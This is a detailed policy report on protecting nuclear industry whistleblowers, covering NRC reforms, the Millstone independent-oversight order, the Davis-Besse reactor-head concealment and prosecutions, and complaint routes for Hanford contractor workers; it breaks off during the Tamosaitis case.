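Executive Order 14300 directed the NRC to rewrite its regulations and issue final rules within 18 months, by November 2026. In July 2026, the employee protection rule for new reactors was still in force, and the NRC was still publishing allegation counts. Changes are clearer in the staffing and inspections that support the allegation program.

The agency had a record number of senior vacancies in 2025 but has since filled significant leadership posts, according to Morgan Lewis, a law firm. In February 2026 it announced a reorganization, which Nuclear News' *NRC reorganization aims to speed up licensing* (2026) linked to the same executive order and to another on cutting the federal workforce. All four regional offices, whose staff handle many of the allegations, now report to one new office. On October 5, 2026, Nuclear News' *NRC reviews first 100 days after reorganization*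 covered a Government Accountability Office report recommending that the NRC start measuring whether its recruitment and retention efforts meet its needs. This suggests that the agency can't yet tell how much its staff losses matter.

Resident inspectors will also spend fewer hours on routine inspections. The NRC dropped five of their inspection procedures and moved the most important checks into others, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). The dropped procedures had found few problems, and the inspectors will use the freed time to support engineering inspections and other oversight. NRC Chairman Ho Nieh said in the NRC's announcement that the changes reflect the industry's strong safety record. The risk for the allegation program is that a technician worried about a pump may be less likely to run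 into an inspector she knows.

The NRC took 71 escalated (more serious) enforcement actions in 2025, down slightly from 73 the year before, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026). Those figures cover violations of every type. Investigations of alleged retaliation rose in fiscal year 2025 but remained well below their pre-pandemic level.

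A worker who reports a hazard also has to trust that the NRC will act against a company the government wants to help. Camacho (2026), in *How The NRC Lost Its Independence*, reported that Trump had fired a Democratic commissioner, replaced the chair and required the White House to review all draft rules. The administration argues that less red tape will get plants built faster. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026), a think tank, warned in July that the rewrite of the rules must not reduce public confidence in the NRC's independence.

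The workload may grow at the same time. The two new reactors at Vogtle in Georgia produced 29 allegations in 2022, while they were under construction, and five in 2024, the year the second one entered service. Palisades in Michigan, which its owner has been bringing back from a 2022 shutdown, had one more allegation in the first half of 2026 than St. Lucie, Quad Cities and the new Vogtle reactors combined. If the government gets the building program it wants, many more sites will be under construction, as Vogtle was in 2022.

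## Repairing a frightened workplace at Millstone

The NRC usually responds to a frightened workforce with extra inspections or a chilling effect letter. At the Millstone plant in Waterford, Connecticut, it went further and kept three reactors shut until their owner, Northeast Utilities, could show that employees felt free to raise safety concerns. It also made the company hire an outside firm to check.

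### The spent fuel concern

To refuel a reactor, operators shut it down and move some or all of the fuel from the core into a pool of water. The fuel keeps giving off heat, most of it in the first days. The pool's cooling system has to remove more heat if operators move the fuel sooner or move more of it. The safety analysis for Millstone's oldest reactor, Unit 1, assumed they would wait 150 hours after shutdown before moving a third of the core, or 250 hours before moving all of it.

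In March 1992 George Galatis, a Northeast engineer, was ordering a part for the pool's cooling system and tried to look up how much heat the system had to remove. According to Time's March 1996 cover story *Nuclear Warriors*, he could not find the figure in the plant's safety report. He then realized that the plant routinely moved the whole core into the pool and ignored the 250-hour wait. By his account, it was putting 23 million BTUs of heat into a pool that engineers had analyzed for 8 million. He feared that if the main cooling system failed at that point, the backup might not remove enough heat.

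In January 1993 Galatis pushed for a meeting with Northeast's director of nuclear licensing, and the company brought in a consultant at his request. By October he was writing to the head of the nuclear group. Eric DeBarba, a Northeast vice president, told Time that the calculations were too conservative and that the pool had never boiled. He called the dispute "legitimate professional differences of opinion".

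That month Northeast did report to the NRC that the pool might have exceeded its temperature limit. But it described a hypothetical refueling that began 150 hours after shutdown and left out at least seven real ones that had begun sooner.

In 1995 Galatis and a citizens' group, We the People, petitioned the NRC, accusing Northeast of knowingly breaking its license for about 20 years. The NRC's inspector general found that the agency's regional staff had known about the full-core practice, but the staff said they had not realized it conflicted with the safety analysis. Headquarters staff had missed chances to check. The chairman of the NRC (1995) acknowledged in a letter to Senator Joseph Lieberman that the refueling practices should have received attention sooner, but said the inspector general had found no evidence of a conspiracy.

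The NRC did not settle the technical dispute until May 1999. Its *Notice of Violation and Exercise of Enforcement Discretion* (1999) supported Galatis on the timing. In ten refuelings between 1974 and 1991, operators had begun moving the full core before 250 hours had passed, and in seven of those before 150. The NRC called this "careless disregard" of its requirements. But it decided that routinely moving the full core was not itself a violation, and it had encouraged the practice to reduce risk during shutdowns. The pool had never exceeded its temperature limit, because operators had connected a second cooling system, though they had no written procedures for doing so.

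Galatis was therefore right that the plant was operating outside its safety analysis, but the danger was smaller than he feared. His concern also mattered beyond Millstone, because the NRC reviewed other plants and found nine sites, with 15 reactors, that had to change their practices or licensing documents.

### The shutdown and the required vote

Time reported that two dozen people at Millstone had claimed that Northeast fired or demoted them for raising safety concerns, and that the NRC had fined the company in two cases. One was the case of Paul Blanch, whose colleagues harassed him after he discovered that some of Unit 3's safety instruments didn't work properly.

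All three reactors were out of service within a month of the Time story. Callan (1998), in *Selected Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station Unit 3*, a report to the commissioners by the NRC's top staff official, gives the sequence:

- **November 4, 1995:** Northeast shut Unit 1 for a planned refueling.
- **January 1996:** The NRC put all three reactors on its watch list of plants that needed extra attention.
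- **February 20, 1996:** Northeast shut Unit 2, because debris could have plugged valves in an emergency cooling system.
- **March 30, 1996:** Northeast shut Unit 3, because some valves did not meet NRC requirements.
- **June 1996:** The NRC moved the reactors to the most serious category on the list. None could now restart unless the commissioners authorized it.

Northeast had shut each reactor itself, for refueling or because of a technical fault, so the NRC only had to withhold permission to restart. That is much easier to defend than ordering a working plant to close because its managers mistreat employees.

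In December 1995 the NRC also set up an independent group to review how Northeast and the agency itself had handled ten years of employee concerns. Millstone had averaged 42 allegations a year. The group concluded in September 1996 that the plant did not tolerate dissenting views and that its managers were reluctant to admit mistakes. Employees also believed managers who retaliated went largely unpunished.

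Northeast's own studies had already identified similar problems in August 1991, May 1995 and January 1996. Managers never followed through on the recommendations because the company lacked a strong enough reason to act.

### The 1996 policy statement

The NRC stated in *Freedom of Employees in the Nuclear Industry To Raise Safety Concerns* (May 1996) that it expected license holders and their contractors to maintain a "safety-conscious work environment", where employees can raise concerns without fear.

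The statement came out during the Millstone shutdown, but a team that reviewed the NRC's protection of whistleblowers had recommended it in January 1994, and the NRC had published a draft in February 1995. The draft called for a "quality-conscious" environment, and the NRC changed the term to focus on safety.

The statement encourages companies to make it safe to tell a supervisor about a problem, and to offer another route for people who would rather not. That route is often an employee concerns program, an office outside the normal chain of command that receives and investigates reports. The NRC also suggested a "holding period", in which a company keeps paying an employee who claims retaliation while someone looks into the claim. It suggested that managers who discipline someone known to have raised concerns consider explaining to coworkers, as far as privacy allows, why the discipline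 was not retaliation.

None of these measures is mandatory. In February 1997 the NRC asked for comments on a more standardized approach, with a list of warning signs and a set of remedies it could order, including employee surveys, independent oversight and a holding period. The industry's trade group objected, as did the Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of the industry, which thought rigorous enforcement of the existing rules would be enough. In November Callan (1997), in *Resolution of Public Comments in Response to Request for Public Comments*, recommended withdrawing the proposal. He conceded that a safety conscious work environment "is not an enforceable requirement". The NRC can penalize a company for retaliation or for failing to find and fix faults, but not simply because its workers are afraid.

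Callan also reported that NRC staff had drafted a bill to make reinstatement take effect as soon as a Labor Department investigation found retaliation. Nearly 30 years later, Congress has not made that change.

### The order for independent oversight

The NRC could still impose requirements on individual companies, and it did so at Millstone on October 24, 1996. Under its *Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight of Northeast Nuclear Energy Company* (1996), the Northeast subsidiary that ran the plant could not restart any reactor until it had carried out a plan for resolving employees' safety concerns and protecting the people who raised them. It also had to hire an independent organization, approved by the NRC, to oversee the plan.

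The order gave the monitor free access to the site and barred members with any previous involvement in the work they would oversee. The monitor had to report to the company and the NRC at the same time, at least every quarter, so managers could not soften a report before the regulator saw it. If employees brought it a safety concern, it had to encourage them to tell the company or, failing that, the NRC. It would pass on the concern itself only if they refused to do either. This made it harder for the monitor to become a substitute for the company's own program.

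The oversight would end when Northeast had shown "by its performance" that it had corrected the underlying conditions to the NRC's satisfaction. That test had no numerical target. Miraglia, the official who signed the order, expected to review the need for oversight 12 to 24 months after the plan began.

Northeast asked a group of volunteer employees to design the plan, which contained more than 130 actions. The company expanded the concerns program from three or four full-time staff to about 25, trained supervisors in the law on retaliation, and set up a panel of employees to watch over the program.

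The company made serious mistakes even while it was carrying out the plan. In the summer of 1997 it disciplined staff connected with the training department, some of whom alleged retaliation. It also punished two contractors who worked on motor-operated valves, then decided it had been wrong and reversed the punishment. Northeast responded by creating an executive review board to check serious disciplinary action before managers took it. Such a board does not catch every bad decision. A board with a similar purpose at the Tennessee Valley Authority approved the firing of Beth Wetzel.

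### How Little Harbor measured the workplace

Northeast chose Little Harbor Consultants, a firm whose members had experience with employee concerns programs and troubled nuclear plants. The NRC interviewed each of them and conditionally approved the firm in April 1997. The contract barred Little Harbor from working for Northeast for 12 months after the oversight ended, so it would have no reason to write flattering reports in the hope of more business.

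The consultants judged the plant against 12 attributes of a strong safety culture. They sorted these under four criteria that Northeast had set itself for restart:

1. Employees are willing to raise concerns.
2. Managers evaluate, prioritize and resolve those concerns effectively.
3. The concerns program deals effectively with issues that employees could not get resolved elsewhere.
4. Managers find and correct the parts of the plant where the work environment is poor.

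Little Harbor graded each attribute and criterion on a five-step scale, from red for a significant weakness, through three levels of yellow, to green for "world class". It considered red or the lowest yellow unacceptable for restart. It interviewed 239 workers in June and July 1997 and 298 in February 1998, drawn from every department, and asked them whether they were willing to raise concerns and trusted the company to handle them properly. The consultants also read case files, sat in on meetings of the concerns program, and investigated incidents such as the punishment of the valve contractors.

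Little Harbor's early findings were critical. In May 1997 it said that the company's plan was adequate but lacked clear criteria for success. In July it found that staff were not following the concerns program's own manual and that some employees had lost confidence in the program. By December it was telling the commissioners that the program was effective, and in April 1998 it rated the plant acceptable for restart on all four criteria. Of the program users it contacted, 88% said they would use the program again. Little Harbor had made about 111 recommendations by then and was still evaluating the company's response to 40 of them.

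The NRC and Northeast tracked other measures too, which the table takes from Callan's 1998 report.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Concerns employees took to the company | 96 in 1996 | 199 in 1997 |
| Allegations to the NRC | 71 in 1996 | 74 in 1997 |
| Employees' rating of their managers, from 1 to 8 | 4.71 in November 1996 | 5.80 in November 1997 |
| "Focus areas", or groups with a poor work environment | 33 in mid-1997 | 9 in March 1998 |

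The first of the four rows is the best evidence. Reports to the company doubled while allegations to the NRC barely changed, which suggests that more people were willing to tell their employer. Northeast had substantiated about 55% of the concerns from each year, so the additional reports were about as well founded as the earlier ones.

The fall in the number of focus areas is the weakest evidence. Northeast had stopped listing groups where it stepped in early to resolve the problem, and NRC staff warned that the count might no longer be useful.

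Millstone's 74 allegations in 1997 were the most from any U.S. nuclear plant that year. The NRC often treats a high count as a sign of fear, but its staff did not do so here, partly because managers were urging employees to speak up. Without the interviews, it would have been hard to tell whether the count reflected fear or that encouragement.

### Restart, penalties and the whistleblowers

On June 15, 1998, the commissioners authorized Unit 3 to restart, and it restarted in July after being shut down for more than two years. Unit 2 followed in May 1999, after more than three years, according to an NRC official who spoke to Connecticut's Nuclear Energy Advisory Council (2000). Unit 1 never restarted.

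NRC staff watched the plant for several months after the first restart. In January 1999 Travers, who had succeeded Callan, recommended ending the oversight (Travers, 1999, *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight of Northeast Nuclear Energy Company*). Travers noted that allegations to the NRC had fallen substantially, but that there was still "some fragility" in the programs while a site-wide reorganization was under way. The commissioners lifted the order early that year, and Little Harbor stayed on as the company's consultant.

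That arrangement required Northeast to change the clause that barred Little Harbor from further work. The NRC staff did not object, and some local residents wanted the firm to stay. But if the NRC lets companies waive such clauses once oversight ends, the next monitor may expect more work from its client and so have a reason to please it.

In December 1997 the NRC fined Northeast $2.1 million, then a record, mainly for failing to keep the plant as designed and failing to fix known problems promptly. It proposed no fine for the fuel pool violations, most of which were too old to penalize. The shutdown cost far more than the fine, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Safety Culture* (2017) says that repair bills and lost revenue nearly bankrupted the company. Northeast also pleaded guilty to federal felonies, including falsifying operators' training records.

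The repair helped the people who had already spoken up much less. Galatis left the industry. In November 1993 Northeast had demoted two supervisors during a reorganization, and a review for the NRC (1999) concluded that the safety issues they had raised were a contributing factor. One of them had backed the complaint about spent fuel and had also doubted the reliability of a valve on Unit 1, and tests later proved him right about the valve.

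The reviewers examined three cases and found enough evidence of retaliation in two. They still advised the NRC to take no enforcement action, because the company seemed to be succeeding in repairing the workplace. That advice would have excused Northeast's treatment of earlier employees because of how it treated current ones. The agency issued notices of violation anyway in April 1999, more than five years after the demotions. It also sent five managers a notice or a letter of reprimand, and did not finish reviewing those actions until January 2000 (NRC, 2000).

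### Would it work without a shutdown?

The evidence that the workplace improved is fairly strong, since the company's surveys, Little Harbor's interviews and the NRC's evaluations all showed it. The improvement also seems to have lasted. The Day's *Millstone's 2020 safety performance reviewed by Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2021) reported three allegations for 2020, no more than the industry average. By then Millstone had a different owner, Dominion Energy, and two working reactors instead of three.

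The cause of the improvement is less clear. Northeast replaced nearly all of its nuclear managers, which might have helped even without the surveys and panels. Little Harbor remarked on the "extraordinary level of resources" the company was devoting to the work environment. Workers may also have given overly favorable answers in interviews, because they knew that the plant could not reopen, and their jobs might not be safe, until the results were good enough.

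The main objection to treating Millstone as a model is that the repair required a shutdown of more than two years, which few regulators can impose. The record supports this objection. Northeast had diagnosed the problem three times without fixing it before the NRC made restart depend on a fix. The Tennessee Valley Authority, whose reactors kept running, violated the order the NRC gave it in 2009.

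A shutdown is probably unnecessary when a regulator finds the problem while it is still confined to one department, as the NRC did at St. Lucie. Much of the Millstone method, including the monitor's simultaneous reports, the interviews in every department and the review of proposed discipline, also costs little compared with closing a reactor.

A company that has ignored its own studies for years needs a stronger reason to change. A regulator that cannot close a plant could attach the same conditions to another permission the company wants, such as a license renewal or an expansion.

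## Acting on an engineer's warning at Davis-Besse

The Davis-Besse nuclear plant stands on Lake Erie near Toledo, Ohio. At three refueling shutdowns in a row, in 1996, 1998 and 2000, its engineers reported that boric acid was building up on top of the reactor, and each time the plant restarted before anyone had found the cause. In March 2002, workers there discovered the most serious safety issue at a US commercial nuclear plant since the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, according to *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO.

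Section 211 protected Davis-Besse's workers, and the NRC had a resident inspector at the plant. Yet two of the engineers who had reported the acid later signed off on letters assuring the NRC that there was no sign of a dangerous leak.

### How the acid ate the steel

The reactor's core sits in a steel vessel full of hot, pressurized water. The vessel's lid, called the head, is about 6.5 inches thick, and 69 tubes called nozzles pass through it to carry the control rods. Operators add boric acid to the water to help control the reaction. The acid corrodes carbon steel, so the head has a thin stainless steel lining on the inside, but not on the outside.

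Water could reach the outer surface of the head in two ways. Joints above the head often leaked at Davis-Besse, which was a nuisance. Water could also leak through a cracked nozzle, which was much more dangerous because the nozzle could eventually break and let the coolant out. Either leak left boric acid on the head, and the engineers' reports blamed the joints each time, according to the appeals court opinion in *United States v. Siemaszko* (Gibbons, 2010).

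On March 6, 2002, the plant's operator, FirstEnergy, happened to find a cavity beside a cracked nozzle after the nozzle moved. The cavity was 5 to 7 inches long and 4 to 5 inches wide and went through the full thickness of the carbon steel. According to NRC (2005), only the lining, 0.2 to 0.3 inches thick, was holding in the coolant. NEI Magazine reported that an NRC inspection team found that the corrosion had been evident since at least 1998 and that the company had missed several chances to identify it.

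### The warnings inside the plant

Engineers could inspect the reactor head only by pushing a camera on a pole through 18 small openings around its base. The gap between the steel and the insulation was two inches at the top. In 1996 radiation limited the engineer Prasoon Goyal to one hour, and he estimated that he saw 50 to 60% of the head. He asked for access doors, but the company never installed them.

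By 2000, red and brown acid was streaming out of the openings, and it blocked the camera at five of them. Peter Mainhardt, another engineer, photographed it and said he gave the pictures to the NRC's resident inspector, who did not recall receiving them. GAO printed a picture of the rust and acid and wrote in the caption that the inspector was shown it during the 2000 shutdown. The NRC may therefore have had the evidence two years before anyone found the cavity.

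Andrew Siemaszko, the engineer responsible for the reactor's cooling system, was in charge of cleaning the reactor head in 2000. He reported that the head should be free of deposits so that inspectors could see the nozzles, and he placed a hold on the restart. His crew used hot water and metal bars but could not clear all the deposits from the top.

The company lifted the hold anyway, on April 27, 2000. Gibbons writes that Siemaszko's supervisor, David Geisen, removed it on the promise that the head would be clean before the plant restarted. The NRC emphasizes Siemaszko's own paperwork, in which he recorded "work performed without deviation" although he knew that acid remained. Both accounts can be true. The condition report quoted in the NRC's order contains both the warning about acid around the nozzles and the assurance that the crew had removed it.

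### The company's case for waiting

In 2001 Oconee, a similar plant in South Carolina, found cracks running around its nozzles, marked by small "popcorn" deposits of acid. Such a crack could let a nozzle shoot out of the head. On August 3 the NRC told high-risk plants, including Davis-Besse, to inspect every nozzle by December 31 or justify waiting. The plants also had to describe anything that had obstructed earlier inspections.

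FirstEnergy wanted to wait until its next refueling, in April 2002, to shut down Davis-Besse. Steve Moffitt, its director of technical services, later testified that an earlier shutdown would have had "quite severe" consequences, including the cost and the effect on fuel use for decades.

Siemaszko supplied the account of past inspections. His first draft claimed that the 2000 inspection had covered 95% of the nozzles. After Goyal questioned this, Siemaszko changed "95%" to "majority" and then to "90%". Rodney Cook, the contractor coordinating the replies, eventually deleted the 90% figure. But FirstEnergy still told the NRC in its September 4 letter that the two-inch gap did not impede inspection. Goyal testified that he refused to sign the cover sheet until Siemaszko and Cook came to his cubicle and Siemaszko assured him that he could see the whole head.

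In October the company sent a table Siemaszko had drafted, with results for each nozzle. A government expert later counted the nozzles on the same inspection videos. The next table compares the two sets of results, using figures from the opinion in Geisen's appeal, which NRC (2010) attached to a legal filing.

| Inspection | Nozzles "viewed", according to FirstEnergy | Visible on the video | Visible well enough to meet the NRC's 2001 standard |
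|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 65 of 69 | 51 | 28 |
| 1998 | 50 of 69 | 43 | 18 |
| 2000 | 45 of 69 | 23 | 5 |

FirstEnergy did not claim that "viewed" met the NRC's standard, so the third column is the fairer comparison. The 1996 figure mattered most because the company argued that if no nozzle was leaking that spring, a new crack would take seven and a half years to become dangerous, well past April 2002.

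Even the inflated figures the company gave the NRC showed that 24 nozzles had gone unseen in the most recent inspection, and the company admitted that acid deposits had hidden some of them. The NRC's bulletin had specifically asked for inspections that deposits did not compromise.

### Why the NRC agreed

The NRC's staff were not convinced at first, and on September 28 they urged FirstEnergy to shut down early. NRC records include a draft order to close the plant by December 31.

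On November 8 Geisen played parts of the inspection videos for the staff. Allen Hiser, an NRC official, testified that Geisen skipped the worst sections of the 1996 tape and did not show the 2000 tape, saying it was even worse. Geisen testified that he had shown the whole 1996 video. According to NIRS, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, an internal NRC message from the same day recorded that a FirstEnergy vice president had acknowledged a "high likelihood" of leaks.

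On November 28 the company offered to shut down on February 16, inspect every nozzle and replace the head at the first opportunity. The NRC accepted on December 4.

The agency's inspector general concluded a year later that the staff had allowed the delay largely because they were concerned about what a shutdown would cost FirstEnergy, according to ENR's *NRC Chairman Blasts IG Report on Ohio Nuclear Plant*. The five commissioners unanimously rejected most of the report. In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, Chairman Meserve (2003) wrote that one of the inspector general's five findings was partly correct and the others were "unjustified, unfair, and misleading".

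The NRC's strongest defense is that FirstEnergy misled it. In its 2005 order against Siemaszko, the agency argued that it would probably have shut the plant down if it had known that acid still covered the head. But by the time it made its decision, the agency knew that acid had hidden nozzles in 2000, and Hiser had heard that the 2000 tape was worse than the ones he saw. The NRC's *News and Correspondence for 2002* dates the staff's evaluation of the company's replies to December 3, 2002, a year after the decision.

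The six extra weeks probably added little to a cavity that had been growing for years. The restart in 2000 did more harm, since it let the acid enlarge the cavity for almost two more years. Still, the inspector general's finding matters for any whistleblower system, because a worker who reports a hazard to a regulator is relying on the regulator to order a shutdown despite its cost.

### Who paid for it

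In January 2006 a grand jury indicted Siemaszko, Geisen and Cook for concealing facts from the NRC and making false statements to it. Others received deferred prosecution agreements, under which prosecutors hold off on charges if the recipient meets agreed conditions.

| | Role | Criminal case | Other penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Siemaszko | Systems engineer | Convicted on three of five counts; three years' probation and a $4,500 fine | Fired; NRC ban until April 2010 |
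| David Geisen | Manager of design engineering | Convicted on three of five counts; three years' probation, a $7,500 fine and 200 hours of community service | Five-year NRC ban, later set aside |
| Rodney Cook | Contractor who coordinated the replies | Acquitted | |
| Prasoon Goyal | Engineer who reviewed the first letter | Deferred prosecution | Fired |
| FirstEnergy | Plant operator | Deferred prosecution | $5.45 million NRC fine |

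The courts also barred both convicted men from nuclear work during their probation, though Siemaszko could ask his probation officer for permission. NRC's *Atomic Safety and Licensing Board Approves Settlement in Siemaszko Case* (2009) put his total time away from the industry at almost eight years.

Geisen's case shows how uncertain these judgments were. Prosecutors offered him a deferred prosecution if he admitted to deliberately causing false statements, and he refused. The trial judge called the evidence against him "a close case". The jury could convict him if it found he had deliberately ignored the truth, even without proof that he knew it. One appeals judge, Merritt, dissented in part because jurors learned that other employees had made deals but not that Geisen had turned one down.

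The NRC's staff argued that the verdict had settled what Geisen knew, but an NRC licensing board set aside his ban in August 2009. A year later the commissioners ordered a review of how NRC penalties and criminal prosecutions affect each other, including how much a person must know before the agency punishes them for deliberate misconduct (Vietti-Cook, 2010, *Staff Requirements*).

### The case against Siemaszko

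Prosecutors argued that Siemaszko knew the inspections were incomplete because he had led one and spent "weeks" watching videos of the others. His table marked ten nozzles from the 1998 inspection as satisfactory with no video needed, but Mainhardt, who ran that inspection, could not remember doing any of it off camera. Siemaszko also wrote that nobody could match the 1996 video to particular nozzles because it had no narration about the camera's position, but the technicians had called out position numbers, and Siemaszko had a map that showed them.

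He continued to vouch for the work in person, telling NRC staff on November 14, 2001, that he was "at peace in his soul" about the 2000 inspection, according to the Department of Justice's *Former FENOC Employee Convicted for Concealing Information from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2008).

The most damaging testimony was about what Siemaszko said afterwards. Goyal recalled him explaining that "Licensing wanted 100 percent". FirstEnergy fired Siemaszko in September 2002, and he filed a retaliation complaint. Eric Calhoun, the federal investigator who handled it, testified that Siemaszko admitted giving the NRC misleading information. Siemaszko reportedly added that the company had seen him as a hero and paid him a $1,000 bonus. The government dismissed the complaint.

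### The case for Siemaszko

Siemaszko said he had pressed to clean the head, and the hold he placed on the restart supports his claim. He had been at the plant only since 1999, so he had no part in the 1996 and 1998 inspections, and he argued that he lacked the skills and guidance to turn other people's videos into a reliable table. On this account he was at worst careless, which is not a crime under the false-statements law.

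Siemaszko also argued that others had rewritten his work. His first draft opened with a sentence limiting its scope, and the final letter left that sentence out. He said that Geisen and a compliance supervisor, Dale Miller, had dictated the footnotes to his table, including the claim about 1996. Miller admitted removing a caveat about four hidden nozzles, though the company disclosed them elsewhere in the same letter. Siemaszko said he initialed the cover sheet before the text was complete. He added that he could not have hidden the red photographs because the NRC's inspector already had them.

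His supporters thought responsibility lay higher up. In a June 2003 press release, reposted by Columbus Free Press (2003), the Union of Concerned Scientists called for the plant's managers to be held accountable before the reactor restarted. The Union and a local group, Ohio Citizen Action, later asked to take part in his NRC hearing.

The appeals court had to read the evidence in the prosecution's favor and ask only whether a reasonable jury could convict, so it did not choose between these accounts. Gibbons accepted that a rational jury could have believed Siemaszko about the 1996 footnote. Goyal had reason to help the prosecution, since his agreement spared him a trial. But Mainhardt and Calhoun also gave damaging testimony, and the videos contradicted Siemaszko's table. The verdict looks sound, though it is harder to defend the fact that he and Geisen were the only people convicted over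 letters that many employees had edited and approved.

### A warning and a false record from the same person

A good law should protect an engineer's warning without excusing later lies. If a warning in 2000 excused false statements in 2001, anyone could write one cautious memo to avoid punishment for lying later. Section 211 excludes workers who deliberately commit violations, but only if they acted without their employer's direction. That exclusion doesn't settle the matter here, because the phrase "Licensing wanted 100 percent" suggests possible pressure from above.

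A person who has signed one misleading document has a strong reason to keep quiet afterward. Goyal could have told the NRC about his doubts during the three months between the first letter and the agency's decision. Section 211 would have forbidden FirstEnergy to punish him for doing so, but he would have been admitting to the government that he had approved a letter he distrusted.

Congress could reduce that risk by shielding individuals from prosecution and NRC bans if they correct a false record before investigators ask about it. The protection would not cover companies. Some employees might sign carelessly and rely on correcting the record later, but a late correction is still much better than none when a reactor is running. The rule would not have protected Siemaszko, who was still defending the inspections in November.

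Regulators could also require companies to submit their engineers' objections with the final document. FirstEnergy's cover sheet had room for initials and a date, and Goyal's emailed doubts stayed inside the company. Attaching objections would protect an engineer whose caveats someone else deletes and make it harder for a manager to claim that he never noticed the warning. Geisen argued that being copied on many of Goyal's emails did not prove he knew or remembered what was in them.

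The simplest safeguard is to ask for the evidence itself. The videos that the government's expert later used existed throughout the autumn of 2001. When Hiser reviewed them during the 2002 investigation, he saw far more boric acid than FirstEnergy's submissions to the NRC had led him to expect.

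## Protecting contractor employees at Hanford

DOE both owns Hanford, the former weapons site in Washington State, and sets its nuclear safety rules. No outside agency can order most of the nuclear work there to stop, as the NRC could have done at Davis-Besse. Private contractors are cleaning up the waste from decades of plutonium production, at a cost of more than $3 billion a year (Cary, *Hanford whistleblower lawsuit alleges time card fraud, other issues were buried*). An engineer there who says a design is unsafe is criticizing the employer and, often, the employer's only customer.

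### Who regulates and who pays

DOE is both regulator and customer, so it needs to hear about hazards but also wants the work finished on time. Its contractors often earn fees for meeting deadlines, so a warning that delays a project can cost them money.

Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988 to give DOE's weapons sites some independent scrutiny. The Board can investigate and hold hearings, and the Secretary of Energy must respond publicly to its recommendations. But the Board cannot license a plant, fine a contractor or order work to stop.

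DOE also often pays its contractors' legal bills. Many of its contracts pay the company a fee plus its allowable costs, which can include the cost of defending a retaliation claim. The rules generally deny reimbursement if a final ruling finds that the company retaliated. A settlement usually avoids such a ruling, so the company may still recover some of its costs. A worker without a salary may therefore face taxpayer-funded lawyers and an employer with little financial reason to settle early.

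ProPublica's *Nuclear Weapons Waste Made Workers Sick* reports that DOE has also spent nearly $12 million on outside lawyers and expert testimony to oppose Hanford workers' claims for state workers' compensation. Over about three and a half years starting in 2023, workers filed 102 new claims, and DOE did not recommend approving any of them. The state approved 75%, and DOE appealed all but seven of those approvals. These are not retaliation cases, and DOE denies responsibility for the illnesses. But workers who have watched the department oppose sick colleagues' claims may not expect it to help them if they lose their jobs.

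### Choosing where to complain

A Hanford worker can choose among several routes, and the deadlines differ enough that it is easy to lose one while trying another.

| Route | Who handles it | Deadline | What the worker can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 CFR Part 708, DOE's own rule | DOE's Office of Hearings and Appeals | 90 days | Reinstatement, back pay and legal costs |
| Section 211 | OSHA, then an ALJ; federal court after one year | 180 days | The same, plus compensatory damages |
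| Federal contractor statute, 41 U.S.C. 4712 | DOE's inspector general, then the department; federal court after 210 days | Three years | The same, plus compensatory damages |
| Hanford Concerns Council | A panel of contractors, whistleblower advocates and neutral members | None | A negotiated solution |
| Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | The Board and its technical staff | None | An investigation of the hazard, but no personal remedy |

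Part 708 protects reports of substantial dangers to workers or the public, as well as reports of violations, fraud and gross mismanagement. It can therefore help a worker whose hazard report doesn't fit section 211. The DOE Office of Hearings and Appeals (2024) explained in a case from Oak Ridge, Tennessee, that it investigates complaints, one of its judges holds a hearing, and its director hears appeals.

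The Energy Department's own complaint process can also be quicker than the Labor Department's. In the DOE Office of Hearings and Appeals' *In the Matter of Addam Pack* (2026), a former employee of Kiewit Nuclear Solutions claimed retaliation for raising concerns about safety procedures at a spent fuel project in Idaho. The judge decided the case six months after it was filed. However, the judge works for the department whose project the worker criticized. The process is also generally closed to workers who are pursuing another legal remedy over the same facts.

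Workers may need a lawyer to use Part 708, because they have to file motions and argue before a judge. GAO's *Department of Energy* (2016) describes a worker who lost because the complaint was too vague. The worker gave more details on appeal, but the department treated them as a new version of events and denied the appeal.

On paper, the federal contractor statute offers workers better protection. It gives them three years to file a complaint, and the inspector general's office investigates the alleged retaliation. Officials from that office told GAO that workers would not need a lawyer for this. A worker who gets no relief within 210 days can ask for a jury trial in federal court. The law began as a pilot program, and Congress made it permanent in December 2016, although GAO's website describes the pilot as expired.

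Its main weakness is that an older contract may not include it. Bechtel has held the contract for Hanford's waste treatment plant since 2000, so a worker there would have to check whether DOE had since added the clause. Section 211 doesn't depend on the wording of the contract. It is probably the better choice for a worker with a clear nuclear safety concern, a lawyer and large losses, particularly in the western states in the Ninth Circuit.

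The mediation council suits a worker who wants to stay in the job and get the problem fixed. It can look at the technical dispute as well as the treatment of the worker, which a judge in a retaliation case usually can't do, but only if the contractor agrees to take part. Its predecessor, the Hanford Joint Council, began in 1994.

The Safety Board is the right place for a worker who mainly wants a hazard investigated. The worker can also file a retaliation claim, and Walter Tamosaitis did both.

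### Walter Tamosaitis

Hanford stores 53 million gallons of high-level nuclear waste in underground tanks, some of which have leaked. DOE hired Bechtel to build a plant that would turn the waste into glass, and Bechtel hired URS Energy & Construction as a subcontractor. Some of the plant's parts have to work for 40 years without maintenance. If plutonium settles in the plant's mixing tanks, it could start a nuclear chain reaction, and trapped hydrogen could make the accident worse.

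Tamosaitis, a URS employee, led a review that identified 28 technical issues. By October 2009 only one, a mixing problem, remained. He wanted until September 2010 to solve it, but Bechtel wanted it closed by June, when a $6 million fee was at stake. According to *Tamosaitis v. URS Inc* (Berzon, 2014), which took this background from his complaint, Bechtel rejected his advice and announced that the issue was closed. Tamosaitis brought a list of 50 environmental and safety concerns to a Bechtel meeting and emailed outside consultants, hoping they would object.

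The emails that followed are unusually direct evidence of motive. A DOE official told Bechtel to use a message about Tamosaitis as it saw fit "to accelerate staffing changes". On July 1, 2010, Bechtel's project director, Frank Russo, forwarded the exchange to a URS manager and wrote, "Walt is killing us. Get him in your corporate office today." URS removed Tamosaitis from the project the next day. He had supervised a $500 million program and now worked in a basement office with nobody reporting to him.

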